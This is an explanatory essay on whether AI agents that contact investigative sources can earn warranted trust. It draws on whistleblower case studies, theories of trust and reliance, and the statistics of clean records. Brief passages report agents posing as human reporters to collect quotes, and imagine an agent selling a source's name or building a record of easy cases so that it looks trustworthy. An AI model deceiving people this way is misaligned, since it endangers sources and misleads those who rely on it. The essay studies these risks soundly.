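# Whether AI agents can legitimately earn reputations that lead people to take personal risks

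## What sources risk and how human investigators earn their trust

Investigations of fraud, corruption and abuse often depend on a source, a person who gives an investigator information at some risk to themselves. Sources usually have to decide whether to talk before they know how the investigator will treat them, so they rely largely on the investigator's reputation, meaning what others believe about how the investigator will behave, based on records or reports of past conduct. Until recently, investigators were always human. AI agents can now do parts of the job. These are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and can themselves contact people, store information and act. Could such an agent earn a reputation good enough to justify a source's trust? If so, when would it be legitimate to use that reputation to ask someone to take a serious risk?

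Suppose a hospital accounts clerk has proof of billing fraud. An AI agent messages the clerk, asking for the documents and saying that it has handled 40 earlier sources and exposed none. The agent acts for a principal, a person or organisation that might be a newspaper or a law firm. It also has a developer, the company that trained its model. The clerk has met none of them and has no easy way to check the figure of 40.

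### What a source stands to lose

Babita Deokaran, whose work was close to the clerk's, was acting chief director of financial accounting at the health department of Gauteng, the South African province that includes Johannesburg. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026) reports that she had found more than 800 million rand in suspicious payments linked to Tembisa Hospital and involving at least 200 alleged shell companies. She told her superiors that she feared for her life, but they gave her no protection. Days later, on 23 August 2021, gunmen fatally shot her in her driveway after she had taken her daughter to school. The timeline in EWN's *The murder of Babita Deokaran and the SIU investigation* records prison terms of between six and 22 years for six men, but five years on the police still had not identified who ordered and paid for the killing. Her death shows that reporting through the proper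 channel can be as dangerous as any other route, and that a source may never learn who the dangerous people are. It is not evidence about reporters' promises, because she had reported to her superiors and not to a journalist.

Most sources who suffer for coming forward suffer less than this. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied whistleblowers in 15 industries to advise governments on a reporting office for the AI industry. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers. Fraud was the most common wrongdoing. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, press reports and academic work. When the record did not settle a question, they marked the case unclear,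 so many of their results are ranges.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common kind (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and 13–23% received death threats. Careers suffered in about half the cases, but a minority of whistleblowers (17–30%) ended up better off professionally.

Knowing all this, the clerk would hand over the documents only if they believed that the investigator would protect the clerk's name, use the material well, and get something done as a result. Beri and Baker also recorded what had discouraged reporting in each case, and two of the most common deterrents correspond to the first and last of those beliefs.

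| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cost | 14 (47%) | 7 (23%) | 9 (30%) |
| Fear of retaliation | 13 (43%) | 5 (17%) | 12 (40%) |
| Doubt that anyone would act | 12 (40%) | 5 (17%) | 13 (43%) |
| Fear of legal consequences | 5 (17%) | 12 (40%) | 13 (43%) |
| Effect on the organisation | 2 (7%) | 25 (83%) | 3 (10%) |

Fear of retaliation could have been present in anywhere from 43% to 83% of the cases, depending on how many of the unclear ones involved it. Without the unclear cases, the top three deterrents each appear in about 70% of the remaining cases. That figure is probably too high, because frightened people are more likely to mention fear in an interview than unafraid people are to mention its absence.

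A deeper problem with using these numbers for the clerk is that all 30 people did report, and most became well known for it. The sample leaves out anyone who was stopped by fear or doubt, and the clerk may turn out to be one of those people. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, and tried to offset it by noting what they could about colleagues who had kept quiet.

Two smaller findings bear on what an investigator can offer. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity, and two of those four later lost it. Beri and Baker attribute the low number mainly to their choice of famous cases and to the stress the whistleblowers were under. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it, so someone else has often already let a source down by the time a reporter hears from them.

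### What human investigators offer

Human investigators answer these doubts mostly through their past work and relationships. Davis writes in *WatchDog*, a column for the Society of Environmental Journalists, that a good reporter's record sometimes attracts a source the reporter has never met, but that knowing the source personally gives better odds. The reporter goes to professional meetings, calls people with boring technical questions without quoting them, and returns to the same contacts for routine stories. After months or years, one of those contacts may produce something important. To shorten the process, Davis suggests asking scientists outside an agency about the scientists inside it, and getting to know the lawyers and congressional staff who already deal with the people the reporter wants to reach.

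Davis also wants the reporter and source to spell out early what each means by phrases like "off the record," because their definitions often differ. A reporter who promises anonymity has to keep that promise, even if it means going to jail.

An employer's standing also helps, though it can matter less than whether a reporter replies. Bastian Obermayer was at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* when a source gave him the Panama Papers, 11.5 million documents on the offshore finance industry. The source had first tried reporters at *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, who did not reply. Obermayer told this story at a 2023 conference, and *Recruiting Secret Sources*, from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), sets out the advice that went with it. Reporters should make their published work easy to find and themselves easy to reach, explain what they intend to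 do, and warn sources of the possible consequences. They should never push an insider to break the law.

One of Obermayer's own anecdotes doesn't quite fit this. To confirm something from inside a company, he telephoned an employee he did not know, talked very fast, dropped the names of the man's superiors and asked him to check the company's system. The man did, although Obermayer had not earned his trust. People sometimes disclose things because a request sounds official and leaves no time to think, and an investigator who gets an answer that way learns nothing about whether the source was right to give it.

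James Risen, a veteran national security reporter, puts the most weight on candour about danger. In The Intercept's *The Journalist and the Whistleblower*, he counts nearly 20 criminal cases over leaks to the American press since the George W. Bush administration, and in almost all of them the government charged the source rather than the reporter. Risen has told would-be sources to go home and think about the risks first, and he tells them about his own past mistakes. He has sometimes declined to publish because the story did not justify the risk to the source. He is surprised that this honesty makes people more willing to talk.

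All of this is practical knowledge from people for whom it worked, and no one has tested which parts of it persuade sources. But much of what seems to persuade them involves sacrifice or risk for the reporter, such as spending years on unproductive lunches or facing the prospect of prison, as Risen did in 2014 for refusing to name a source. An AI agent could keep up friendly contact with thousands of people for years with little effort, so the clerk could infer much less from its patience than from a reporter's. A judge also couldn't jail an agent for refusing to name a source, and whether the law would let it refuse is a separate question. It is not even obvious that the clerk could *trust* an agent the way people trust someone who owes them something, rather than just rely on it as they would on a lock.

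### Jason Leopold and Natalie Edwards

A reputation can be genuine and still lead a source to harm. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards was a senior adviser at the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. She believed that people at the Treasury were breaking the law. She had taken her concerns to its inspector general and to Congress but hadn't got the action she wanted. In the summer of 2017 she came into contact with Jason Leopold, an investigative reporter at BuzzFeed News.

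Leopold was a respected journalist. Bill Grueskin, writing in the Columbia Journalism Review before Edwards's sentencing, credits him with a gift for getting documents from government agencies through freedom-of-information requests. In 2018, while Edwards was still supplying him with documents, Leopold and his colleagues were finalists for a Pulitzer Prize. Prosecutors said she sent him about 50,000 documents, including about 2,000 suspicious activity reports, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Former Treasury Official Was Sentenced To 6 Months In Prison*. A government employee who wilfully discloses such a report outside official duties commits a felony.

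Reporters' conversations with confidential sources almost never become public. These did because both sides quoted them in court filings, drawing on a WhatsApp record of more than 2,400 pages. In January 2018, Leopold asked for more files so that he could push a story further, acknowledging that this was "a big ask" and that she could say no. In another message, he thanked her for trusting him so far and wrote, "I am asking you again to trust me." He promised to publish nothing until she had seen it, said he was very good at his job, and assured her, "You and everyone else will be protected."

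The FBI arrested Edwards in October 2018. The Treasury suspended her indefinitely, revoked her security clearance and stopped her pay and benefits (Popovich, 2022, *U.S. Treasury Whistleblower Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards Released from Prison*). She also lost her home. In January 2020 she pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose the reports, while Leopold faced no charges. On 3 June 2021 a federal judge sentenced her to six months in prison and three years of supervised release (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former Senior FinCEN Employee Sentenced To Six Months In Prison*). She entered prison that September and was released on 24 January 2022, about a month early.

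Nothing suggests that Leopold gave Edwards away. Investigators found her by examining the use of government computers, then obtained warrants for her personal email and phone records. When they arrested her, she was carrying a flash drive of the reports. They also found her messages to Leopold on a mobile phone, since encryption had protected them only in transit. Edwards had been careless too. She kept confidential files in a work folder with an obscene name, and her daughter, aged 12 or 13, found a box of government papers in the house. Risen argued in The Intercept that the government does not need a reporter's mistake to find a source who holds a security clearance. He has some stake in saying so, because critics said mistakes at The Intercept had helped identify another source, Reality Winner, but the Edwards case supports his claim.

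How much blame Leopold deserves is open to dispute. Edwards's lawyer argued that he had "cultivated" her, and the judge agreed, but added that the law expects officials to refuse such approaches. The lawyer conceded that Leopold had neither forced nor tricked her, but claimed that he had said he was acting for congressional staff and had attended meetings with them. BuzzFeed News's editor-in-chief flatly denied this. Edwards had her own anger to vent, and had been trying to get someone to listen long before she met Leopold. She might well have leaked to another reporter who promised her nothing.

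Still, Leopold could not keep the promise. He could refuse to name Edwards, and apparently did, but "protected" also covered the Treasury's computer logs and her phone records, which he did not control. Edwards would not appear in a count of sources Leopold had exposed. An agent could likewise truthfully claim to have handled 40 sources and exposed none, even if several of them were out of work or in prison. The clerk would want to know what happened to the sources as well as what the agent did.

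### What AI does in investigations now

Investigative journalists have so far used AI mostly to work on documents, data and leads, according to a 2026 review of 44 academic and industry studies by CNTI, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation. For instance, *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution* was looking for doctors who had sexually abused patients, and used machine learning to pick out about 6,000 likely cases from a collection of over 100,000 regulators' documents. The Swiss broadcaster SRF trained a classifier on real and fake Instagram profiles and caught influencers buying followers. Other newsrooms have searched satellite images for bomb craters, or matched messy procurement records against leaked files to uncover collusion. Journalists in these studies regard building sources, persuading people and judging what a document means as their own part of the work.

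Research of this kind lags behind the technology. Most of the tools in the review are classifiers and search systems that a journalist directs, and few are agents. One reason CNTI gives for the division of labour is that AI works from existing data, so it cannot produce or verify information that nobody has yet digitised. That limit applies to a system that only reads files, but an agent that can write to a hospital clerk can ask for such information. By October 2026, the Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* could describe five outlets, in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy, that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check.

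A few agents have approached people on their own behalf, with poor results when they were open about doing so. *The bots can write. Nobody will talk* (Pachal, 2026) describes an agent called Winnie that applied for a freelance job at Pachal's publication and offered to interview people for case studies. It had sent 113 emails to 63 organisations, received one reply, from Pachal, and done no interviews. An agent that Amanda Hoover built at Business Insider did better. It conducted live virtual interviews and disclosed what it was, though it flattered people and skipped obvious follow-up questions. Pachal attributes its success to the interviewees knowing Hoover and understanding that the exercise was an experiment, so they were in effect trusting her.

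Other agents got their quotes by lying. Landymore's *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists* summarises an investigation by Model Republic, which reported that a site called The Wire by Acutus used agents posing as human reporters to collect comments from real experts. Landymore calls the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Three examples are too few to establish much, but none yet shows people talking to an agent because of its own reputation.

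None of these agents asked anyone for more than an interview or a comment. As of December 2026, nobody has documented an AI agent asking a human source to risk dismissal, prosecution or violence. The clerk's dilemma is therefore hypothetical, and its least realistic detail is the record of 40 protected sources, since no agent has been documented protecting even one.

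## Whether an AI agent can be trusted or only relied on

If the record were real and the agent had protected 40 sources, the clerk might reasonably expect it to protect one more, but many philosophers would deny that this expectation amounts to trust. They distinguish trust from reliance, which means acting on the expectation that something will behave a certain way, without believing that it owes this to anyone. Whether the clerk trusts the agent or only relies on it affects what the record needs to show and whom the clerk could fairly blame if their name got out.

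### Betrayal and disappointment

The usual way to tell trust from reliance is to ask what reaction would be justified if the expectation failed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells the philosopher Katherine Hawley's example of a shelf that collapses under a vase. The vase's owner can be disappointed, but it would be inappropriate to feel betrayed by the shelf. If a friend had promised to keep the vase safe and then sold it, feeling betrayed would be appropriate.

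We rely on some people the way we rely on shelves. In her 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier mentions Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he didn't keep his hours for their sake.

The test concerns which reaction would be justified. A clerk exposed by an agent might feel betrayed even if that reaction is unjustified. People also use the word "trust" more loosely in everyday speech. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, argues that people really do trust objects, for instance when they trust a ladder to hold their weight. Paul Faulkner allows for a "predictive" trust, which consists of relying on someone and believing that they will deliver. The clerk could certainly have that kind of trust in an agent. The dispute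 is about the kind of trust that can be betrayed, and what must be added to reliance to produce it.

### Goodwill, interest and commitment

Baier argues that trusting someone means depending on their goodwill towards you, rather than on their habits, fears or self-interest. She writes, "We can still rely where we no longer trust." For example, if someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have to go on buying there, counting on the shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep the poisoner out.

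Baier also observes that people usually trust someone *with* something, and leave them some discretion over how to look after it. The discretion has limits. A friend who hears about your troubles should keep them private, but usually shouldn't try to fix them without asking. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it. The clerk would be entrusting an investigator with documents and a name, and the investigator would decide what to redact, which experts to consult and when to publish. An agent that sent the whole file to the police for the clerk's own good would exceed its discretion as the babysitter did, with far worse consequences.

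The political scientist Russell Hardin based trust on interest instead. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argues that I trust you because you value our continuing relationship, which gives you reasons of your own to take my interests into account. He calls this "encapsulated interest", and it doesn't require affection. This fits a reporter who has gone back to the same contacts for years, but it fits the clerk less well, who has one set of documents to offer and may never hear from the investigator again. Wanting a relationship to continue also doesn't guarantee the other person's safety. Jason Leopold had good reason to keep up his relationship with Natalie Edwards, and he used it to ask her for more files.

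Hawley's main objection to accounts like these was that they get distrust wrong. In *Trusting What Ought to Happen*, Tallant (2022) repeats her example of an honourable person who campaigns to have her imprisoned for crimes she did not commit. She can't rely on this person for help and knows they wish her ill, yet she need not distrust them, because they are open and honest about what they are doing. The clerk might see a scrupulous lawyer for the hospital in the same way.

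Hawley therefore defined both attitudes through commitment. You trust someone to do something if you believe they have a commitment to do it and you rely on them to meet it. You distrust them if you believe they have the commitment but do not rely on them to meet it. If a colleague always brings too much lunch and you eat the leftovers, you are only relying on their poor judgement of quantities. Once you two regularly eat together and have talked about tomorrow's lunch, you may have grounds to feel betrayed if the colleague brings none. Where nobody has made a commitment, neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. Hawley imagined two armed strangers meeting in a lawless desert. If one shot the other, the shooter would show many vices but would not be untrustworthy.

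Competence is central to this account because commitments are. In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, Hawley (2015) points out that a nice person who can't say no, and so takes on more than they can do, is untrustworthy without being dishonest. Leopold's assurance that Edwards would be protected looks like an example, if he meant it. The opposite fault is hedging so much that one promises nothing. An agent that offered only to *try* to keep the clerk's name secret would avoid breaking its word, but it would leave the clerk with very little to trust.

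Tallant thinks that Hawley's definition counts people as trusting even after they have lost trust, if they have to keep relying. Suppose Elizabeth orders food for an important work dinner, then learns from a friend that the company is sincere but incompetent. It is too late to make other arrangements, so she still relies on the company, and it still has its commitment, but she surely no longer trusts it. A clerk who learned something alarming about the agent an hour after sending the documents would be in much the same position, because the clerk couldn't get them back. Tallant proposes instead that you trust someone to do something if you believe that they ought to do it and would do it if called upon.

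On this view, a person can trust something even when it is inappropriate to do so, because trusting depends on what the person believes. People plainly can trust a machine in this sense, so the claim that AI cannot be trusted has to mean that trusting it would be a mistake.

### Ryan's argument against trusting AI

The best-known version of that claim is a reply to the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had called for AI systems that are themselves trustworthy. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, grants that people can have confidence in AI, believe it competent and make themselves vulnerable to it. The argument that this still falls short of trust goes roughly as follows:

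1. Trust takes more than a confident prediction. The person who trusts must also expect the other party to act out of goodwill, or out of a normative commitment, meaning a sense of what it ought to do given their relationship.
2. Goodwill requires being moved by the thought that someone is counting on you. That takes feelings, which AI lacks.
3. A normative commitment requires understanding the relationship, being free to decide whether to keep faith, and being open to blame for the choice. AI does not meet these conditions.
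4. People can therefore rely on AI, but cannot properly trust it.

To support the first premise, Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. Staff who know this can rely on him without trusting him. Ryan also draws on Onora O'Neill, who argued that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but need not agree about whether to trust them. Former enemies, for example, sometimes sign a peace treaty despite their records. If O'Neill is right, the clerk can learn a good deal from a record about whether to rely on someone, human or machine, but the record can't settle whether to trust them.

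The second premise, that AI systems have no feelings, is unproven. Ryan set aside general AI as speculative and discussed only narrow systems built for limited tasks, whose apparent emotions were "pre-defined" responses. An agent that works out for itself which accounts clerk to approach and what to promise is not following that kind of script. But flexible behaviour does not show that an agent has feelings, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. This uncertainty may still make it unreasonable for the clerk to trust the agent, because Baier thinks reasonable trust requires, at a minimum, no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. If the agent feels nothing, the clerk should expect indifference, however polite its messages are.

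To support the third premise, Ryan relies heavily on a worry about companies avoiding blame. It would be absurd for a manufacturer to blame a self-driving car for a crash caused by a fault in the car's software. That is a good reason to hold manufacturers responsible, but it does not prove that the AI bears no responsibility, because several parties can share responsibility for one harm.

In another, more helpful example of Ryan's, a friend asks you to keep a secret, then tells you he has a politician locked in his basement. You should tell the police, and a trustworthy person has to be able to see that. An agent might also break a confidence for a reason it thought was good, and the clerk would want to know beforehand which reasons it would accept. If it judged badly, it could produce an apology, but it is hard to say what it would mean for the agent itself to answer for the mistake.

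### Three replies

One reply is that Hawley's account requires commitment, not feelings, so an agent without goodwill might still be trusted. She understood commitments very broadly, to include those that are implicit, unwelcome, or simply part of a role. A written promise to keep a name secret looks like a clear example. But it is doubtful that an agent can have a commitment if nobody can hold it to one, which brings back Ryan's third premise.

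Hawley might not have welcomed the extension. According to Bennett's *Trusting groups* (2023), she was sceptical even about trust in groups of people, because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not carry over to them. Karen Jones, whose account of trust resembles Baier's, seems more open to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as writing in 1996 that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." But her examples in the same passage are firms and government bodies, so she was probably not thinking of software.

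A second reply, which Ryan accepts, is that people can trust those behind the agent. Users of the auction site eBay rely on its software to work, but they trust the company not to let them be cheated. Bennett argues, against Hawley, that groups can have the commitments that trust requires. If Bennett is right, the clerk could trust a newspaper to keep its promise and rely on the newspaper's agent to carry it out, much as a source might rely on a newspaper's safe.

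This is a sensible arrangement, but the clerk has only a message, and needs to know that the newspaper exists, that the agent works for it, and that somebody there has authorised the promise. The clerk also has to trust more than one party, since the principal decides what to do with the documents and the developer has shaped how the agent behaves when nobody is watching it. Which of them is responsible for the request is a separate question.

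Perhaps, though, the clerk doesn't need to trust the agent in the rich sense. Their safety depends on whether their name gets out, and they can rely on the agent to protect it without knowing whether it means well, as a climber relies on a rope. Of the three replies, this one is the most useful to the clerk, because it replaces a question about the agent's inner life with one that evidence could answer.

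A rope has no discretion, but the agent would need it to handle situations that neither the clerk nor any earlier source had foreseen, such as an offer from the hospital or a plausible request from another agent that claimed to work for the same newspaper. To rely on the agent in those situations, the clerk would need evidence about how it tends to choose. That evidence would cover much of what Baier wanted to know about a person, but not whether there is any feeling behind the choice.

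### When trust is warranted

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, proposes a test for whether trust in an AI system is warranted. In the paper's terms, a person trusts a system to keep a particular "contract," such as keeping a name secret, when the person thinks it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't. The trust is warranted if the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would fall if the system were made worse at keeping the contract. If it wouldn't, the trust is unwarranted, even if the system happens to behave well. Ryan would call most of this reliance rather than trust, but the test is useful for both.

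The agent's message alone does not justify the clerk's confidence, even if the figure of 40 protected sources is true, because the agent could have sent the same message if it had exposed half of them or never had any. The clerk needs evidence that would probably be different if the agent were unsafe, such as the word of an editor they can identify and question, or the results of an outside test. If the agent is able to keep a secret but might choose not to, the evidence must cover its disposition as well as its ability.

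Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, describe in more detail what such evidence might look like. They work at Google, which develops AI agents, and they are concerned with "epistemic" agents, which pursue knowledge without sustained human input and affect what other people come to know. An agent that collects evidence of billing fraud would be one. They set three requirements:

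- **Competence.** The agent should pass tests supervised by experts, including deliberate attempts to make it fail, and should be able to tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation.
- **Falsifiability.** It should make claims that others can show to be wrong, leave a trail of the evidence behind them, and state the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold.
- **Virtuous behaviour.** It should be truthful, admit the limits of its knowledge, and revise its beliefs when the evidence changes.

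An agent that reliably behaves like this counts as trustworthy whatever its internal states, so Marchal and colleagues bypass Ryan's second premise. They acknowledge that current systems fall short of this standard. They describe the honesty of leading models as limited and brittle, and they note that a model's stated reasoning can be a plausible story about an answer it had already reached. An explanation can also do harm, because people sometimes become more confident just because one is given.

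The framework is about knowledge, so it needs adapting before it can help the clerk. The main virtues it lists are those of a good informant, and they don't include keeping secrets. But the framework does apply directly to what the agent tells the clerk. An agent with the right kind of humility would say that it can't control the hospital's computer logs, which is the sort of warning Edwards needed.

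Falsifiability is harder to arrange. An agent's claim to have exposed none of its 40 sources is easiest to check if somebody can find and question them, but an agent that made this possible would put them in danger. Marchal and colleagues recognise a related problem with their proposed secure digital credentials, which would record an agent's owner and underlying model. Systems that track who did what could also be used for surveillance. An auditor sworn to secrecy might reduce the conflict between checking the claim and protecting the sources, although the clerk would then have to trust the auditor, who would at least be a person.

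### What the record would have to show

The accounts give the clerk different answers, and each requires something different of the record.

| Account | Can the clerk trust the agent? | What the record must be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Baier | Only if it has goodwill, which nobody can currently establish | Concern for earlier sources |
| Hardin | Only if it has an interest in the clerk that outlasts the handover | Care for sources who had nothing more to give |
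| Hawley | Perhaps, if the promise counts as its own | Commitments kept, out of all those made |
| Ryan | No, but the clerk can rely on it and trust the people behind it | Consistent behaviour by the system, and good faith by those people |
| Marchal and colleagues | Yes, if its conduct meets the standard | Competence, openness to checking, and candour |

Baier's requirement is the hardest to meet, because goodwill, habit and fear of punishment can all produce the same 40 outcomes. An agent can't go to jail to protect a source, as a reporter can, but its record could include cases where it kept a secret even though betraying the source would have served its assigned goal. Such cases would be some evidence about its priorities, but not about whether it cared. Hardin's requirement is easier to investigate, by looking at what the agent or its principal did for earlier sources after publication,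 when those sources were no longer useful.

Under Hawley's account, counting exposures is the wrong way to judge the agent. The clerk would need to know what the agent had promised each of the 40 sources, since "I won't name you" is a much smaller commitment than "you will be protected." The clerk would also want to know whether any sources were promised publication or legal help and never got it. It would count in the agent's favour if it had turned a few people away because it could not keep them safe.

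If the clerk relies on the agent without trusting it, the agent's motives and promises matter less, and the similarity between its earlier cases and the clerk's matters more. The earlier cases are useful evidence only if the same system handled them, under instructions similar to its current ones, for people in comparable danger. A record of forty sources whom nobody tried to identify would be almost no evidence of how the agent would treat a clerk whose employer was looking for the leak.

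## What a good record proves, and when it keeps its holder honest

A record like the agent's could help the clerk by showing how the agent tends to behave, and by giving the agent, or whoever profits from its work, something to lose. In *Seller Reputation*, Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) illustrate the difference with a restaurant. Diners learn how talented a chef is by eating the food or hearing about it. But a chef who owns the restaurant also decides whether to buy fresh ingredients or cheap ones, and may buy fresh only because a bad meal would drive customers away. Past meals are good evidence of the chef's talent, which lasts, but weaker evidence of which ingredients the chef will buy next. They show only that buying fresh has been profitable so far, and the chef might stop in the week before selling the restaurant.

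### What 40 clean cases show

Suppose the figure of 40 is true, any exposure would have come to light, and each case was an independent test with the same chance of exposure, p. The probability that the agent would get through all 40 cases without exposing anyone is then (1 − p)⁴⁰. This is 67% if p is 1%, and 13% if p is 5%. It falls to 5%, the usual cut-off in statistics, when p is 7.2%. The 95% upper bound on the chance of exposure in each case is therefore about 7%, meaning that an agent with any higher risk would produce a record this clean less than one time in 20.

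Doctors use a shortcut for this calculation, the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in n cases, and n is more than about 30, the upper bound on its risk is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded fellow surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. By this rule, it takes about 3,000 clean cases to show that a risk is below 1 in 1,000. Few reporters could protect that many confidential sources in a career, though an agent might.

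The best estimate of p depends on what one believed beforehand as well as on the record, so it need not equal the upper bound. Someone who initially thought every value of p from 0 to 100% equally likely would, after forty clean cases, put the chance of exposure in the next case at 1 in 42, or 2.4%. But nobody starts out that ignorant. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means starting from everything else one knows and then seeing how far the clean cases shift it. The clerk knows that the agent made contact uninvited and that its sender is hard to check. Forty cases are too few to outweigh a strong suspicion based on facts like these.

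The 7% bound also depends on assumptions that are probably false. The table shows how the bound changes when one of them fails and the others hold.

| Assumption about the 40 clean cases | 95% upper bound on the chance of exposure |
|---|---|
| Independent, comparable to the clerk's, and any exposure would be known | 7% |
| Only one exposure in five becomes known | 36% |
| Exposures cluster, so that one follows another nine times in ten | 38% |
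| Only five of the 40 cases resemble the clerk's | 45% |

### Betrayals that nobody reports

A source who loses their job may never find out how the employer identified them. If the agent sold the name, both it and the employer would have good reason to keep quiet. The clerk's 7.2% bound therefore applies only to known exposures. If only one exposure in five becomes known, the bound on all exposures is five times as high, or 36%, and the best estimate of someone who started from complete ignorance rises from 2.4% to about 12%. If fewer than about one exposure in 14 became known, 40 clean cases could not rule out even an agent that exposed every source.

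One in five is only an illustration, since no agent has a record from which to measure the real share. Medicine has a similar problem with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. In an example from *Missing data as data*, if 99% of a city's people answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary is probably rare there, but the same result from 10% of the people is much weaker evidence. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance warns companies not to calculate how common a side effect of a drug already on sale is from the reports that people happen to send in. The clerk's evidence is weaker still, because the total comes from the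 party that would be at fault.

The length of time matters because a case that has gone well so far can still go wrong. An agent that keeps a source's name can expose that source years after the story appears, so a record of exposing no sources shows only that none have been exposed yet.

This way of reasoning puts new agents at a disadvantage. An agent with three clean cases has an upper bound of 63%, even if it is perfectly safe. The high bound reflects a lack of evidence rather than bad conduct, so it is a reason to look for other evidence about the agent.

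### One system, many cases

The agent's 40 cases all depend on one system, so a single weakness could expose every source. A false story that persuaded the agent to reveal one name might work just as well for the next, and a thief who got into its files could take all the names at once. If 40 reporters had each protected one source, we could infer little about the others from a weakness in one.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, study this problem using nuclear plants and self-driving cars as examples. Software failures can cluster because difficult conditions last for a while, as when driving conditions suddenly change and a car makes several mistakes in a row. A failure can also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next one more likely. Their model has two unknowns: the overall chance that a run of the software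 fails, and the chance that a run fails if the previous one did.

Clustered failures could weaken the clerk's evidence. Suppose an agent exposes one source in ten overall. If its cases were independent, it would have a 1.5% chance of handling 40 in a row without an exposure. Now suppose a second agent has the same overall rate, but after an exposure it has a 90% chance of another in the next case. Its chance of 40 clean cases in a row would be 58%. The second agent is just as dangerous, but its failures come in bunches with long clean stretches between them, and the clerk may have met it during one of those stretches.

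Salako and Zhao show that when failures may cluster, a cautious assessor should sometimes have less confidence in a system after a flawless run than after a run with a few failures. This is probably because a flawless run fits both a reliable system and one whose failures cluster, while a few isolated failures would count against clustering. They also find that more flawless testing can eventually lower the confidence of an assessor who had too little to begin with. They identify conditions in which assuming independence makes little difference, but somebody has to show that those conditions hold, and the agent's message doesn't help the clerk do that.

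A shared store of names is probably the most extreme case. *8M Confidential Crime Tips Hacked, Compromised* (Alger, 2026) reported that in March 2026 hackers claimed to have taken more than 8 million confidential tips from P3 Global Intel, a company that handles crime tips. Its parent company was still investigating at the time of the report. The tips went back to February 1987, according to SC Media's *Massive Crime Stoppers informant breach compromises over 8.3M records*. One tipster, quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Millions of ‘anonymous’ crime tips exposed in massive Crime Stoppers hack*, had written, "Please, this must remain anonymous." Anyone who had judged the service a year earlier by the share of tips that had leaked might have counted millions that hadn't, but that count would have been almost no evidence about whether a hacker could get into the database.

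The breach is also relevant to betrayals that go unreported. SC Media says the stolen material included an internal page where the company's clients could seek tipsters' internet addresses, even though the company publicly promised anonymity. If so, tipsters might never have learned about the page without the hack.

### Easy cases and hard ones

Bar-Isaac and Tadelis warn researchers to ask what a reputation is a reputation for. An agent might have a well-earned reputation for protecting people who complained about cafeteria prices, and the clerk would learn little from it. Suppose an employer was actively looking for the source in only five of the 40 cases. Five is too few for the rule of three, so the bound comes from the exact formula, (1 − p)⁵ = 5%, which gives the 45% in the table.

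Adding more easy cases wouldn't help much, because a treacherous agent also keeps a name secret when nobody wants it. An agent waiting for a valuable secret to sell would even have a reason to collect easy cases, to look trustworthy when that secret came along.

An AI agent has one advantage over a reporter here, because a tester can put it through thousands of hard cases with invented sources. But a system can pass a small test and still fail in wide use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to estimate that risk. For each request in a test set, they estimate the probability that it will make the model behave in the unwanted way. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of requests grows, which let them forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

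Another method is to rerun samples of real past conversations with a new model before its release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) warns that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about one in ten. Past conversations may also differ from those the new model will have. When a model behaves deceptively, testers often depend on its written reasoning to learn what it intended. An agent that recruits sources would be especially hard to test this way, since there are no past conversations of that kind to replay. Testing it on invented cases would be better than not testing it, and far better than testing it on many easy real ones.

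### Why honesty has to pay

Besides serving as evidence, the record could protect the clerk by giving the agent a reason to behave well, even if the agent was not honest by nature. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this happens for firms. They assume that managers care only about wealth, that no court will enforce their promises, and that buyers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it. A firm that sells poor quality at a high price makes an extra profit once, but every buyer hears about it, and nobody ever pays the firm a high price again.

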